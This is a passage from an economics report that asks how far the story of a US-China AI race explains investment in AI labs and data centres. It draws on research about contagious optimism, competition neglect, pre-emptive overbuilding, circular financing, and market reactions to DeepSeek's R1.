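To estimate the effect on the economy, they put their results into a model. Optimistic managers hire more, which raises demand for other companies' products, so even pessimistic companies produce more. Growth and other companies' optimism then make more managers optimistic the following year. In the main version of the model, the added demand roughly doubles the direct effect of optimism on hiring. The economy would produce about 7% more if all managers were optimistic than if all were pessimistic, so a fall of 10 percentage points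 in the share of optimists would reduce output by about 0.7%.

On this basis, Flynn and Sastry estimate that falling optimism accounted for 32% of the drop in American output in 2000–02 and 18% of the drop in 2007–09. They also attribute 19% of the variance of output, meaning the size of its swings around the trend, to changes in optimism. These estimates depend on how strongly demand multiplies the direct effect:

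| Assumed multiplier | Share of 2000–02 fall | Share of 2007–09 fall | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 (main estimate) | 32% | 18% | 19% |
| 1.33 (from separate empirical research) | 22% | 12% | 17% |
| 0.56 (if people work less as they get richer) | 9% | 5% | 4% |

The main estimates are at or near the top of the range. Flynn and Sastry's own data imply a multiplier of about 1.4, so optimism probably explains closer to a fifth than a third of the fall in 2000–02. That is still a large effect for optimism that contains no information about the future.

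### AI as a topic

Flynn and Sastry (2025) wrote in *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, that when one company starts talking up the power of AI, others seem to follow. They added that stories about new technologies tend to be more volatile than the economy's overall mood.

Flynn and Sastry's estimates, however, suggest that the story about AI itself spreads only weakly between companies. For the 2024 paper, they scored company reports for nine stories that Shiller had identified as recurring in American history, including the story that automation and AI will replace almost all jobs. They also used software to find 100 topics from words that tend to appear together. Of the 38 stories and topics that helped to predict optimism, automation and AI was the least contagious. When the share of companies telling this story rose by 10 percentage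 points, any given company was only about 1.5 points more likely to tell it the next year.

The data end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and track a story about workers losing their jobs, so they don't show that the AI race story spreads slowly. Some of the words used to identify the job-loss story, such as "appear" and "show", could occur in a report about anything.

The method can also pick up things that aren't stories. Nine of the 38 were contagious enough in the model to go viral, but three of those consist largely of words such as "solid", "scheme" and "line". These look like leftovers from document formatting and may have spread because companies adopted the same filing software.

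### Talking about AI and investing in it

In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) examined whether talk about AI leads Chinese companies to spend on it. They followed about 2,300 listed companies from 2018 to mid-2025, excluding financial firms and information technology providers. They measured talk by counting AI terms in company reports, giving extra weight to companies that exaggerated in their presentation slides. They measured investment with an index based on patents, spending on software and data, and the pay of technical staff.

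Companies that talked more about AI invested more. A company whose talk was one standard deviation above the average for its industry scored 0.052 standard deviations higher on investment in the next quarter. But when Wen and Guo added firm fixed effects, which compare each company with itself over time, the figure fell to 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. Companies that are good at technology both talk about AI and invest in it, but a given company doesn't invest more after it starts to talk more. Among companies that had trouble raising money, more talk predicted slightly less investment. Wen and Guo report that Li (2025) found a similar gap between talk and hiring in American companies.

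This seems to conflict with Flynn and Sastry, who found that a company invests more in the years when it is more optimistic, but the two studies measure different things. A positive tone across a whole annual report probably reflects how managers feel about their business, while a company can easily mention AI just to please investors. Wen and Guo found that the companies that talked most about AI and invested least had earlier promoted blockchain and the metaverse, with few results. Wen and Guo's investment index is also fairly crude, since it would count much technical work unrelated to AI.

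Talk did affect investors. A one standard deviation increase in talk was associated with a share-price gain of about 1.3% in the days around an earnings announcement, and institutions that trade frequently bought more of the shares. Long-term institutions paid attention to investment instead, and reduced their holdings in companies that talked a lot and invested little. After 180 days the gain from talk was no longer reliable, and in these companies it had turned into a large loss. Part of that loss comes from the method, because Wen and Guo identified these companies by how little they invested over the following year, which investors couldn't have known at the time.

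A story can bring in money without changing how the company telling it behaves. Evidence about what AI executives say is therefore not enough to show that the story changes what their labs do. A chief executive could talk about China only because investors like to hear it, and the lab would still get the money.

### What carries over to the race story

The research supports the second link of the claim in general. Beliefs that later results don't justify can raise real investment, and companies pick up such beliefs from one another. The research is much weaker evidence about the AI race story in particular.

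The race story is partly about fear. Flynn and Sastry's dictionary lists "against" and "losses" as negative words, so an executive who warned of losses in a contest against China would be rated more pessimistic. But the executive might be giving that warning to justify spending more. A measure of optimism could therefore get the direction of the story's effect on spending wrong.

An even bigger problem is that both studies compare companies with each other, and remove whatever affects all the companies in an industry, or in the whole sample, at the same time. That makes sense for studying why one company invests more than another. But almost everyone who invests in AI has heard that the United States and China are racing. If the story raised investment in every lab at once, this method would remove its effect.

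Investors in private labs also differ in that they usually can't sell their shares within days and can ask to see the company's accounts. They probably behave more like the long-term institutions in China than like the frequent traders. But a few very large companies supply much of the money for AI, and Flynn and Sastry found that large companies' optimism influences others. A change in optimism at one cloud company could therefore matter more than the same change at many ordinary firms. Rivals might also follow that company for reasons that have little to do with stories, such as competition neglect, which means misjudging how much everyone else will build.

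The effect sizes in these studies don't carry over easily to AI labs either. Anthropic spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than Epoch AI estimated it spent in all of 2025. An effect of 3.7 percentage points a year would hardly be noticeable next to that growth. For the race story to explain much of the money going into labs, it would have to affect them far more strongly than optimism affects an ordinary company. That is possible, because nobody knows what advanced AI will be worth and investors have few facts to check a story against, but these studies don't test it.

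Separating the story from the news is also harder for AI, because an event such as DeepSeek's release of R1 supplies both at once. One way around this is to ask people for their reasons. Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) asked more than 10,000 American households and 100 experts to explain a rise in inflation in their own words, and turned each answer into a diagram of causes and effects. Households explained the same events very differently, often in politically charged ways. Researchers could ask the people who fund AI labs similar questions to see how often they cite a race with China, and whether investors who cite it pay more for the same company.

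## Why do rivals build more than they can sell?

Competing companies often respond to the same promising market by building at the same time, and end up with more ships, cables or data centres than customers will pay for. Economists have two main explanations. Companies may misjudge how much their rivals are building, or they may judge it correctly and build anyway because arriving late would cost them more than idle equipment. Better information about rivals' plans could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

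### Buying ships at the wrong time

Dry bulk ships carry loose cargo such as coal, iron ore and grain. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) found that when these ships' earnings were high, owners paid more for used ships and invested more in new ones, but their returns afterwards were low.

Greenwood and Hanson explain this with a model in which shipowners make two errors. They expect a jump in demand to last longer than it does. They also underestimate how many ships other owners will order in response to the same high earnings (competition neglect), and those additional ships bring earnings down.

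Shipowners can lose money by extrapolating from current earnings. Moutzouris and Nomikos (2019), in *Asset Pricing with Mean Reversion*, found a correlation of only 0.58 between ships' annual earnings in one year and the next. If a ship earns $1 million more than average this year, its owner should therefore expect it to earn about $580,000 more than average next year, $340,000 the year after and $200,000 in the third year. An owner who thinks that 80% of the excess carries over each year would expect $510,000 in the third year, about when a ship ordered today might arrive.

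Competition neglect can do even more damage. Suppose five firms each see that the market has room for 100 more units of capacity. Each expects the other four to add 10 units apiece, or 40 in total, so it adds the remaining 60. All five do this, so the industry adds 300 units where there was room for 100. Either two thirds of the new capacity stands idle or the firms cut prices until none of them earns what it planned.

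A much smaller error would still cause trouble, because every firm makes it:

| What each firm expects from each rival | What each firm adds | Industry total | Share of new capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100 | 100% |
| 19 | 24 | 120 | 83% |
| 15 | 40 | 200 | 50% |
| 10 | 60 | 300 | 33% |

The example exaggerates, because real firms can watch their rivals' orders and stop partway. But Greenwood and Hanson also estimate that modest errors in expectations can cause very large swings in prices and investment. Moutzouris and Nomikos reproduced the main features of the market for used ships with a model in which only 5% of investors extrapolate strongly. They have in mind newcomers with plenty of money and little experience of shipping, such as private equity funds.

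Low returns after a boom don't prove that anyone made a mistake. Investors may knowingly accept lower returns in good times because they are more comfortable with risk, and Moutzouris and Nomikos list changing attitudes to risk as another possible explanation. They also note that nobody has surveyed shipping investors about their expectations. Economists have instead inferred the errors from what owners paid and ordered.

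Similarly, *Boom and Gloom* finds that hotels built during local booms underperform. Economy hotels underperform just as much, although the site should matter less for them, which suggests that a shortage of good sites isn't the cause. The study treats competition neglect, the failure to account for what rivals will do, as one of the more promising explanations. But hotel developers in the same town also learn from one another, so they may simply be copying each other.

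### Building early on purpose

A company can also overbuild without misjudging its rivals. It may build early to take a market before they can, which is called pre-emption. A company with capacity ready can sign customers to long contracts while its rivals are still building. It can also deter competitors. Once a company has paid for a plant, it will keep running it at any price that covers the running costs, so a rival that hasn't built yet has to expect low prices.

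Suppose two companies each expect half of a market worth 100. Either can spend 20 on extra capacity that the market doesn't need, in order to sign up customers before the other is ready. A company that does this alone wins 80 of the 100. The table gives your company's profit in each case:

| | Rival waits | Rival builds early |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 50 | 20 |
| **You build early** | 60 | 30 |

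Each company earns more by building early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build early and earn 30 each, when they could have earned 50 each if both had waited. Goswami (2026) argues in *The AI Investment Cycle* that large technology companies face this kind of prisoner's dilemma. Falling behind in AI could destroy a company, while investing too much would only cost it money, so each invests heavily.

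The result depends on how much of the market the early builder takes. If it would win only 60 of the 100, both companies would wait. Building alone would earn 40, less than the 50 from waiting, and building in response to a rival would earn 30, less than the 40 from waiting. In this example, they switch to building once the early builder's share exceeds 70. A story that persuades both companies that the winner will take most of the market can therefore cause overbuilding even though customers want no more than before. If the story is false, the companies have made a mistake after all, but about the winner's share rather than about each other.

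Uncertainty normally encourages companies to wait, because a plant is hard to sell if demand disappoints. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes earlier research on how this reason to wait conflicts with the incentive to build before rivals do when the winner takes everything. The more a company expects to lose by coming second, the stronger its reason to build before it knows whether the technology works.

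Pre-emption helps to explain overbuilding in container shipping, where far fewer companies compete than in dry bulk. *Learning and Investment under Demand Uncertainty in Container Shipping* (Jeon, 2017) models companies that correctly anticipate how their rivals behave. The companies forecast demand from past trade and give recent years more weight, with a figure from ten years ago counting 45% as much as the latest one. They overbuild partly because a new ship takes some of its cargo from competitors' ships, which benefits the owner but not the industry.

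Jeon estimates that investment between 2006 and 2014 would have been 34% lower if a single company had controlled the whole industry, and 17% lower if the competing companies had known the true pattern of demand. The two causes also reinforce each other, because a boom makes companies more optimistic just when they have the most to gain from taking rivals' business. But customers benefited from the extra ships. Jeon estimates that a monopoly would have left customers on routes between Asia and Europe $42 billion worse off.

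### The fibre boom

In the late 1990s, companies built far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, partly because of a false statistic that internet traffic was doubling every three months. According to a news report quoted in Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*, belief in that figure led more than a dozen companies to build expensive networks. A 1996 law had opened the American telephone industry to new competitors, and investors were eager to fund them.

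The best-known version of the claim was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) recounts that the US Commerce Department published it in April 1998 and that department officials repeated it in many speeches. *Business Week* and a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission were still making similar claims in 2000. Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* found no hard data to support them. Traffic was only about doubling each year.

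Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in one year and nearly 2,000-fold in three, compared with 8-fold in three years if it doubles annually. A company that used the false figure to plan its network three years ahead would have overestimated traffic by a factor of about 250.

Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, traced the Commerce Department's figure for traffic growth to a paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed it to Mike O'Dell of UUNet. UUNet was an internet provider owned by the telephone company WorldCom. According to Odlyzko, its executives were mostly talking about how fast they were adding capacity to their own network. Other companies mistook this for growth in demand and built to meet it. The figure was easy to believe because traffic had grown about that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when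 the web was new.

Global Crossing laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, while Qwest, Level 3, Williams and others laid them across the United States, often along similar routes. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through one strand of fibre, which greatly increased how much data each strand could carry. By 2002, only a few per cent of the fibre in the ground was carrying traffic. This makes the waste look worse than it was, since digging a trench costs much more than putting extra strands in it, so a sensible company would have laid some spares. But the companies had borrowed heavily and couldn't fill even the capacity they had switched on.

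Bandwidth prices collapsed. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting to accounting fraud, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Telecom shares lost roughly $2 trillion in value, and hundreds of thousands of people lost their jobs. The bankruptcies also hurt the surviving companies, because competitors that had shed their debts could charge less.

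The fibre was still usable, and new owners bought networks for a small fraction of what they had cost to build. Google and other companies later acquired unused fibre. Cheap capacity helped make video streaming and cloud computing possible. Most of the benefit went to later buyers and their customers rather than to the investors who had paid for the cables.

The fibre boom probably involved both kinds of overbuilding. The traffic statistic encouraged companies to extrapolate, but even a correct forecast wouldn't have justified a dozen overlapping networks unless each company expected most of the others to fail or hold back. The boom is a good example of a simple story spreading alongside heavy investment, but it is less certain how much of that investment the story caused, because some companies may have used the statistic to raise money for networks they already wanted to build.

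### Too many data centres?

AI chips are mostly in use, unlike the fibre of 2002. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) points to high use of existing data centres and estimates that, at current prices, new ones would quickly pay for themselves. Microsoft and Google rent computing power from much smaller companies because a large new data centre takes two to four years to build, according to TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race*. Customers have also signed up for years ahead. Google's cloud business had a backlog of $462 billion in orders, nearly double that of a quarter earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Wall Street’s $800 Billion AI Data Center Bet Is Showing Cracks* (2026).

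Busy data centres are weaker evidence of future demand than they seem. Ships are also busy at the top of a shipping boom, when owners order too many new ones. Because construction takes years, a shortage today shows that companies built too little a few years ago, but not that they will find customers for what they are building now.

The backlog may also overstate demand from outside the industry. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes widespread "circular financing". Chip makers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI labs, and the labs commit to buying chips or computing power from them for years. A cloud company's backlog then depends partly on whether the labs can keep raising money or increase their revenue fast enough to pay.

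Demand from ordinary businesses is growing, but from a low base. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score companies' annual reports for AI adoption. In 2025, 11% of these large American companies had integrated AI deeply and another 10% were using it to produce goods or services, up from a combined 5% in 2022. But technology companies made up two thirds of the adopters, so much of the demand still came from the sector that was selling AI. An optimist could argue that demand has room to grow because other industries have hardly started.

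People who think AI is a bubble emphasise who will bear the losses if growth comes late. The BIS expected the five largest cloud companies to spend over a trillion dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026. Their spending was growing faster than their earnings, and some were borrowing to fund it. AI companies raised $243 billion by selling bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the global economy*. Roytburg (2025) reports that Alex Davis, an investor whose firm backs AI companies, expects a "significant financing crisis" among speculative data centres in 2027 or 2028.

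Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, goes further and argues that the boom can't last because AI will do little for productivity. This was a bold prediction in April 2026, and faster progress since that summer has made it less plausible. Storm also raises the possibility of a price war, which is more worrying for investors because it could hurt them even if AI succeeds. Ma (2026), in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, reports one sceptic's warning that cloud companies could face high costs, fierce competition and thin profits. Airlines' shareholders often did badly even though air travel transformed the world.

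A glut of AI chips would also leave behind less of lasting use than the fibre glut did. Fibre can stay useful in the ground for many years, while cloud companies write off AI servers over five or six, and some investors think even that is too slow. The buildings and power connections would last longer, but even a building can lose its purpose if it is in the wrong place. *I Badly Want a Map to the Likely Consequences* (DeLong, 2025) quotes an executive at a data-centre developer who worried that sites used only for training models might become sheds full of obsolete chips within ten years.

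*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, uses a model to estimate how much companies overinvest when they compete for a few dominant positions. It puts their investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if lower prices would attract less new demand, because more of each company's gains would then come from its rivals. The model assumes winner-takes-most competition, so its estimates can't be used to test whether AI really works that way.

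*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives evidence that coming first may not win a company much, because its lead can be short. The paper tracks sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between AI models. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and newer models from rival companies took four fifths of what it lost. However, large businesses with long contracts switch more slowly, and the know-how that a lab carries into its next model loses value much more slowly than the model itself.

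Zhang and colleagues even conclude that, if companies' strategies stay fixed, they invest too little in the race to develop models. A new model takes revenue from rivals, which benefits its developer but not society. It also gives customers more value than they pay for, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that this benefit is larger than the revenue taken from rivals. Their conclusion contradicts the BIS paper less directly than it seems to, because they studied models, while much of the money in the BIS paper goes into data centres and chips. An investor couldn't use either result to tell whether a particular data centre will make a profit.

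*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates what would justify the planned investment. In its model, the spending makes sense if companies expect a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7, with a chance of further booms. The extra growth in the American economy by 2030 could then be 5 to 58 percentage points, so the same data centres could turn out to be far too many or far too few.

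Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, judge each part of the industry separately. They find solid revenue behind the largest chip and cloud companies, and more signs of a bubble in speculative data centres and the valuations of some private AI companies. The likely reasons for overbuilding also differ. The big cloud companies announce their spending plans and watch each other closely, so if they overbuild, the reason is more likely to be pre-emption than a failure to notice what their rivals are doing. Smaller developers who build before they have a tenant are more like the dry bulk shipowners, because they can't easily see how many others have had the same idea.

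Physical limits may prevent some of the excess. 24/7 Wall St. expects companies to complete only 84 of a planned 157 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. But the BIS warns that shortages of power and chips can also worsen overbuilding, because companies sign long contracts to secure supplies before their rivals do.

Some evidence suggests that companies are hurrying to build because of a story. DeLong quotes a remark from 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon were buying up data-centre capacity because "popular opinion is that it’s a winner-takes-all market". The BIS likewise suspects that companies are investing partly because they think only a few of them will dominate. But this story is about companies competing for customers, not about the United States racing China.

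## How much of the money can be traced to the race story?

Governments often talk about an AI race between nations but supply little of the money that goes into AI. Most of it comes from cloud companies and private investors, who usually give commercial reasons for investing. The race story may still influence them even when they don't mention it, so it helps to separate the investments that funders publicly justify by citing the race from the rest, and then look for signs that the race story influenced the rest too.

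### How much money there is

The two largest independent labs have raised enormous sums since the start of 2025:

| Date | Lab | Amount raised | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion |
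| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $11 billion of a planned $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (stock-market listing) | $81.3 billion | $1.75 trillion after one day |

OpenAI's figures come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) and Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). For Anthropic, Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists the private rounds, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the proceeds of the listing. Together, the two companies' rounds and Anthropic's listing come to about $300 billion. SpaceX raised another $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), but SpaceX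 also builds rockets and satellites.

The cloud companies spend much more than this. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

These totals include some spending that has nothing to do with AI, and they leave out other companies that invest in it. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) corrects for both. It subtracts what the big cloud companies spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all the growth since then went to AI, and adds investment by private and foreign companies. It forecasts about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States.

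Even the corrected figure far overstates the money for frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to recommending posts and advertisements or to serving smaller AI companies.

The most quoted projection is larger still. Mills reports, citing Goldman Sachs, that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years. The figure probably comes from *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), which gives $7.6 trillion for 2026 to 2031, a span of six calendar years. Lee and Greenbaum call this a scenario, not a forecast. They started with Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's future sales, assumed that Nvidia would account for 75% of spending on computing hardware, and worked out what buildings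 and power supplies the chips would need. The $7.6 trillion is therefore what the boom would cost if it continued as Wall Street expects, and most of that money has not been committed.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab spends $8 billion of it renting computers from the same company, which spends $6 billion on chips to serve the lab. Adding up the funding round, the cloud revenue and the capital spending gives $24 billion, but the cloud company's cash has fallen by only $8 billion, including the $6 billion it spent on chips.

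Leases cause a similar problem. Fitzgerald notes that Meta will pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas and rent them starting in 2028 and 2029. If the developers report the full cost of the buildings and Meta later reports the leases as investment, an industry total will include the same buildings twice. Goldman Sachs leaves out such leases where it can, but some companies don't report them separately.

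Spending commitments make the totals even harder to interpret. Deutscher reports that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments in July 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September. The companies will spend this money over several years, so adding it to forecasts of future spending counts it twice.

Grogan describes how the loop between cloud companies and labs can also raise the labs' valuations. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's cloud and chips. An ordinary investor would press a lab to keep its computing bill down, but Amazon earns money from that bill. High spending then helps justify a higher price in the next funding round, which raises the value of Amazon's stake. By February 2026 Amazon valued its stake at $60.6 billion, using its own models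 because there was no market price.

OpenAI's $122 billion round also relied on the company's suppliers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, together about two thirds of the total. Amazon will pay $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone.

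Grogan argued in March 2026 that this circular financing was collapsing and that the era of large labs was over. Events have since contradicted the claim about large labs and weakened the one about financing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue more than covered its computing bill without Amazon's help. In November, stock-market investors who had no cloud services to sell were willing to pay far more for the company than Amazon's earlier valuations implied.

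The loop doesn't depend on a race between nations. It could magnify an investment made out of fear of China, but it would magnify one made in response to rising sales just as much.

### Public money and political favours

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title but offers labs little new money. It mostly tells federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres, make federal land available for them and promote exports of American AI.

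Donald Trump presented the Stargate project at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, planned to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Trump named China as a competitor and promised to use emergency powers to help supply electricity. But the money was private, and some of it overlaps with OpenAI's funding rounds and Oracle's capital spending. OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly already planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate in March 2024, so the idea can't be attributed entirely to the race story, although that story may have helped the project win official support.

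Direct payments to American labs have been small by comparison. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Public money has a larger role in Europe and China. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, about €50 billion of it public, and said the AI race was far from over. China set up a state-backed AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, in January 2025. Two months later it announced a wider technology fund that officials expected to attract 1 trillion yuan, about $138 billion, over twenty years. That is about $7 billion a year for several technologies, less than Google spends on capital projects in two weeks.

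Political favours could be worth more to a lab than grants. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that the government will impose limits that halve the value of a company otherwise worth $1.75 trillion. They should pay about $88 billion less for it. If a president cited the race and convinced them that he wouldn't impose such limits, he could add that $88 billion to the company's value without spending anything. This is probably the most important way the race story could affect private investment, and it couldn't be identified from the totals above.

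Anthropic's experience shows that a lab can attract investors without the government's favour. The US government declared the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026 and tried to exclude it from federal contracts. Its revenue still more than tripled in the first quarter, and its valuation more than quadrupled between February and November. Investors may have expected the dispute to end, and a court later blocked the ban. But if they had invested mainly because they expected the government to protect Anthropic as a national champion, the dispute should have done more damage.

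### Investors who pitch the race

Some private investors present their funds as a way to help America win. Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund is the clearest case among AI investors. But when a fund buys shares on the stock market, the money goes to the sellers rather than the companies. The purchases help the companies only indirectly, by making it easier for them to sell new shares at a good price.

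Venture capital firms do give companies new money. In January 2026 Andreessen Horowitz announced more than $15 billion in new funds and described its mission as ensuring that America wins the next hundred years of technology. It allotted about $1.2 billion to its American Dynamism fund, which backs companies it considers important to the country, including defence and manufacturing companies. Most of the rest went to funds for ordinary software, infrastructure and growing companies. The firm invested in these fields long before it talked about national victory, so the slogan may have changed how it describes its investments more than which ones it makes.

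JPMorgan Chase gave a rare estimate of how much financing it would have provided anyway. In October 2025 the bank announced a ten-year, $1.5 trillion plan to finance industries important to American security, including AI. It said it had already expected to provide about $1 trillion of this. By the bank's own estimate, concern about national security explains at most a third of the total. The plan also covers minerals, medicines, energy and shipbuilding, so AI labs will get only a fraction of the extra $500 billion.

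### Ordinary commercial capital

The cloud companies explain their spending mainly by customer demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counts executives' mentions of superintelligence when they present their results, and found none at Amazon or Google that quarter. This suggests that executives save much of their race talk for Washington. They may still worry about China, but they have good reason to talk about profits when they address shareholders.

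*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) found strong demand for AI and "monstrous" spending in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Fitzgerald reports that the four largest spenders had $62 billion left over the previous twelve months after paying for their operations and investments, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in that quarter.

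Commercial rivalry can explain why companies go this far. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race*, presents a model in which earnings rise exponentially with the skill of a company's AI. To see what this implies, imagine a company that earns $20 billion a year, and suppose that every $10 billion it invests raises its earnings by half:

| Investment | Annual earnings afterwards | Extra earnings from the last $10 billion |
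|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| $20 billion | $45 billion | $15 billion |
| $30 billion | $67.5 billion | $22.5 billion |

Each step pays better than the one before, so the company has no reason to stop until lenders refuse to lend it more. If skill rose only with the logarithm of investment, the extra earnings could shrink and the company would stop sooner. Kuhle built the model to explain competition in human education and applies it to AI by analogy, so it is not evidence that AI pays off this way. But it shows that companies could invest up to their borrowing limits without any belief about China.

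The size of the AI boom doesn't require an unusual explanation. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to reach 2.8% of American GDP in 2028, up from 1.8% in 2026. It estimates that spending on earlier technologies of similar importance peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP.

### The DeepSeek test

DeepSeek's R1 made the race between the United States and China look closer than many American investors had thought. If they were investing mainly because of that race, they might have expected the United States to buy more chips and electricity in response, and so paid more for shares in the companies that sell them.

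Instead, shares in those companies fell sharply, though only after a delay. DeepSeek had reported in a December 2024 paper that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, but the big fall came on 27 January, after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, a record one-day loss at the time.

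Economists usually analyse an episode like this with an event study. They estimate how much a share would have moved that day if it had followed the market as it normally does, and attribute the rest of its movement to the event. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 1.5% on 27 January. If Nvidia's shares normally moved twice as much as the index, the market would account for 3 percentage points of their 17% fall and DeepSeek for the other 14.

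That estimate depends on which dates the study covers. If it starts on 20 January, it also includes the Stargate announcement, which lifted AI shares. If it covers only 27 January, it assumes that investors learned about DeepSeek that day, although they could have read about the cheap training run a month earlier. The delay suggests that investors responded to the story's sudden spread as well as to the facts.

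Shares in Constellation and Vistra, power companies that investors expected to supply data centres, fell by 20% or more, while shares in Meta, Apple and Salesforce, which stood to gain from cheaper AI, rose. This pattern fits a story in which AI would need less hardware than people thought, not one in which Chinese progress forces American companies to build more.

On 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment", and the next day Trump described it as a wake-up call for American industry. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expected cheaper AI to lead to much more use of it. He cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines increased the total use of coal. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% on 28 January, which still left them about 10% below their price before the previous day's fall.

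The companies' spending plans soon went up. Alphabet said in early February that it would spend about $75 billion in 2025, compared with $53 billion in 2024. Amazon planned about $100 billion, up from $83 billion. Microsoft and Meta kept to the large increases they had announced before shares fell. The four companies now expect to spend nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2024.

Higher spending fits both the race explanation, in which America responded to its Sputnik moment, and Nadella's argument, which predicted it without any rivalry between nations. Mark Zuckerberg used both kinds of argument with investors on 29 January, saying that heavy infrastructure spending would give Meta an advantage and that it mattered for the country that the world's standard for open AI models be American. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the race story raised investment, though it is good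 evidence that stories can move AI share prices quickly.

### Does the money follow revenue?

The main rival explanation is that investors are paying for better models and the revenue they bring in. Labs usually report annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. By the end of July it had reached $65 billion, according to 鲍's article *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI's was then about $30 billion, bringing the two labs' combined annualised revenue to nearly $100 billion.

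The sum is approximate because Anthropic includes sales made through Amazon's and Google's clouds, while OpenAI leaves out sales through its partners. Neither figure measures revenue actually earned over a year.

Valuations have grown more slowly than revenue at Anthropic, and investors now value the two labs at similar multiples:

| Lab | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
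|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $380 billion (February 2026) | $9 billion (end of 2025) | 42 |
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion (November 2026) | $65 billion (end of July 2026) | 27 |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $50 billion (end of September 2026) | 25 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic's revenue grew about sevenfold and its valuation rose less than fivefold, so the ratio of valuation to revenue fell by about a third. It would have fallen further if the table used revenue from November. The ratio should have risen if the race story had made investors willing to pay more for the same business. But investors normally pay a lower multiple as a company gets bigger, so the story could still have kept the ratio higher than it would otherwise have been.

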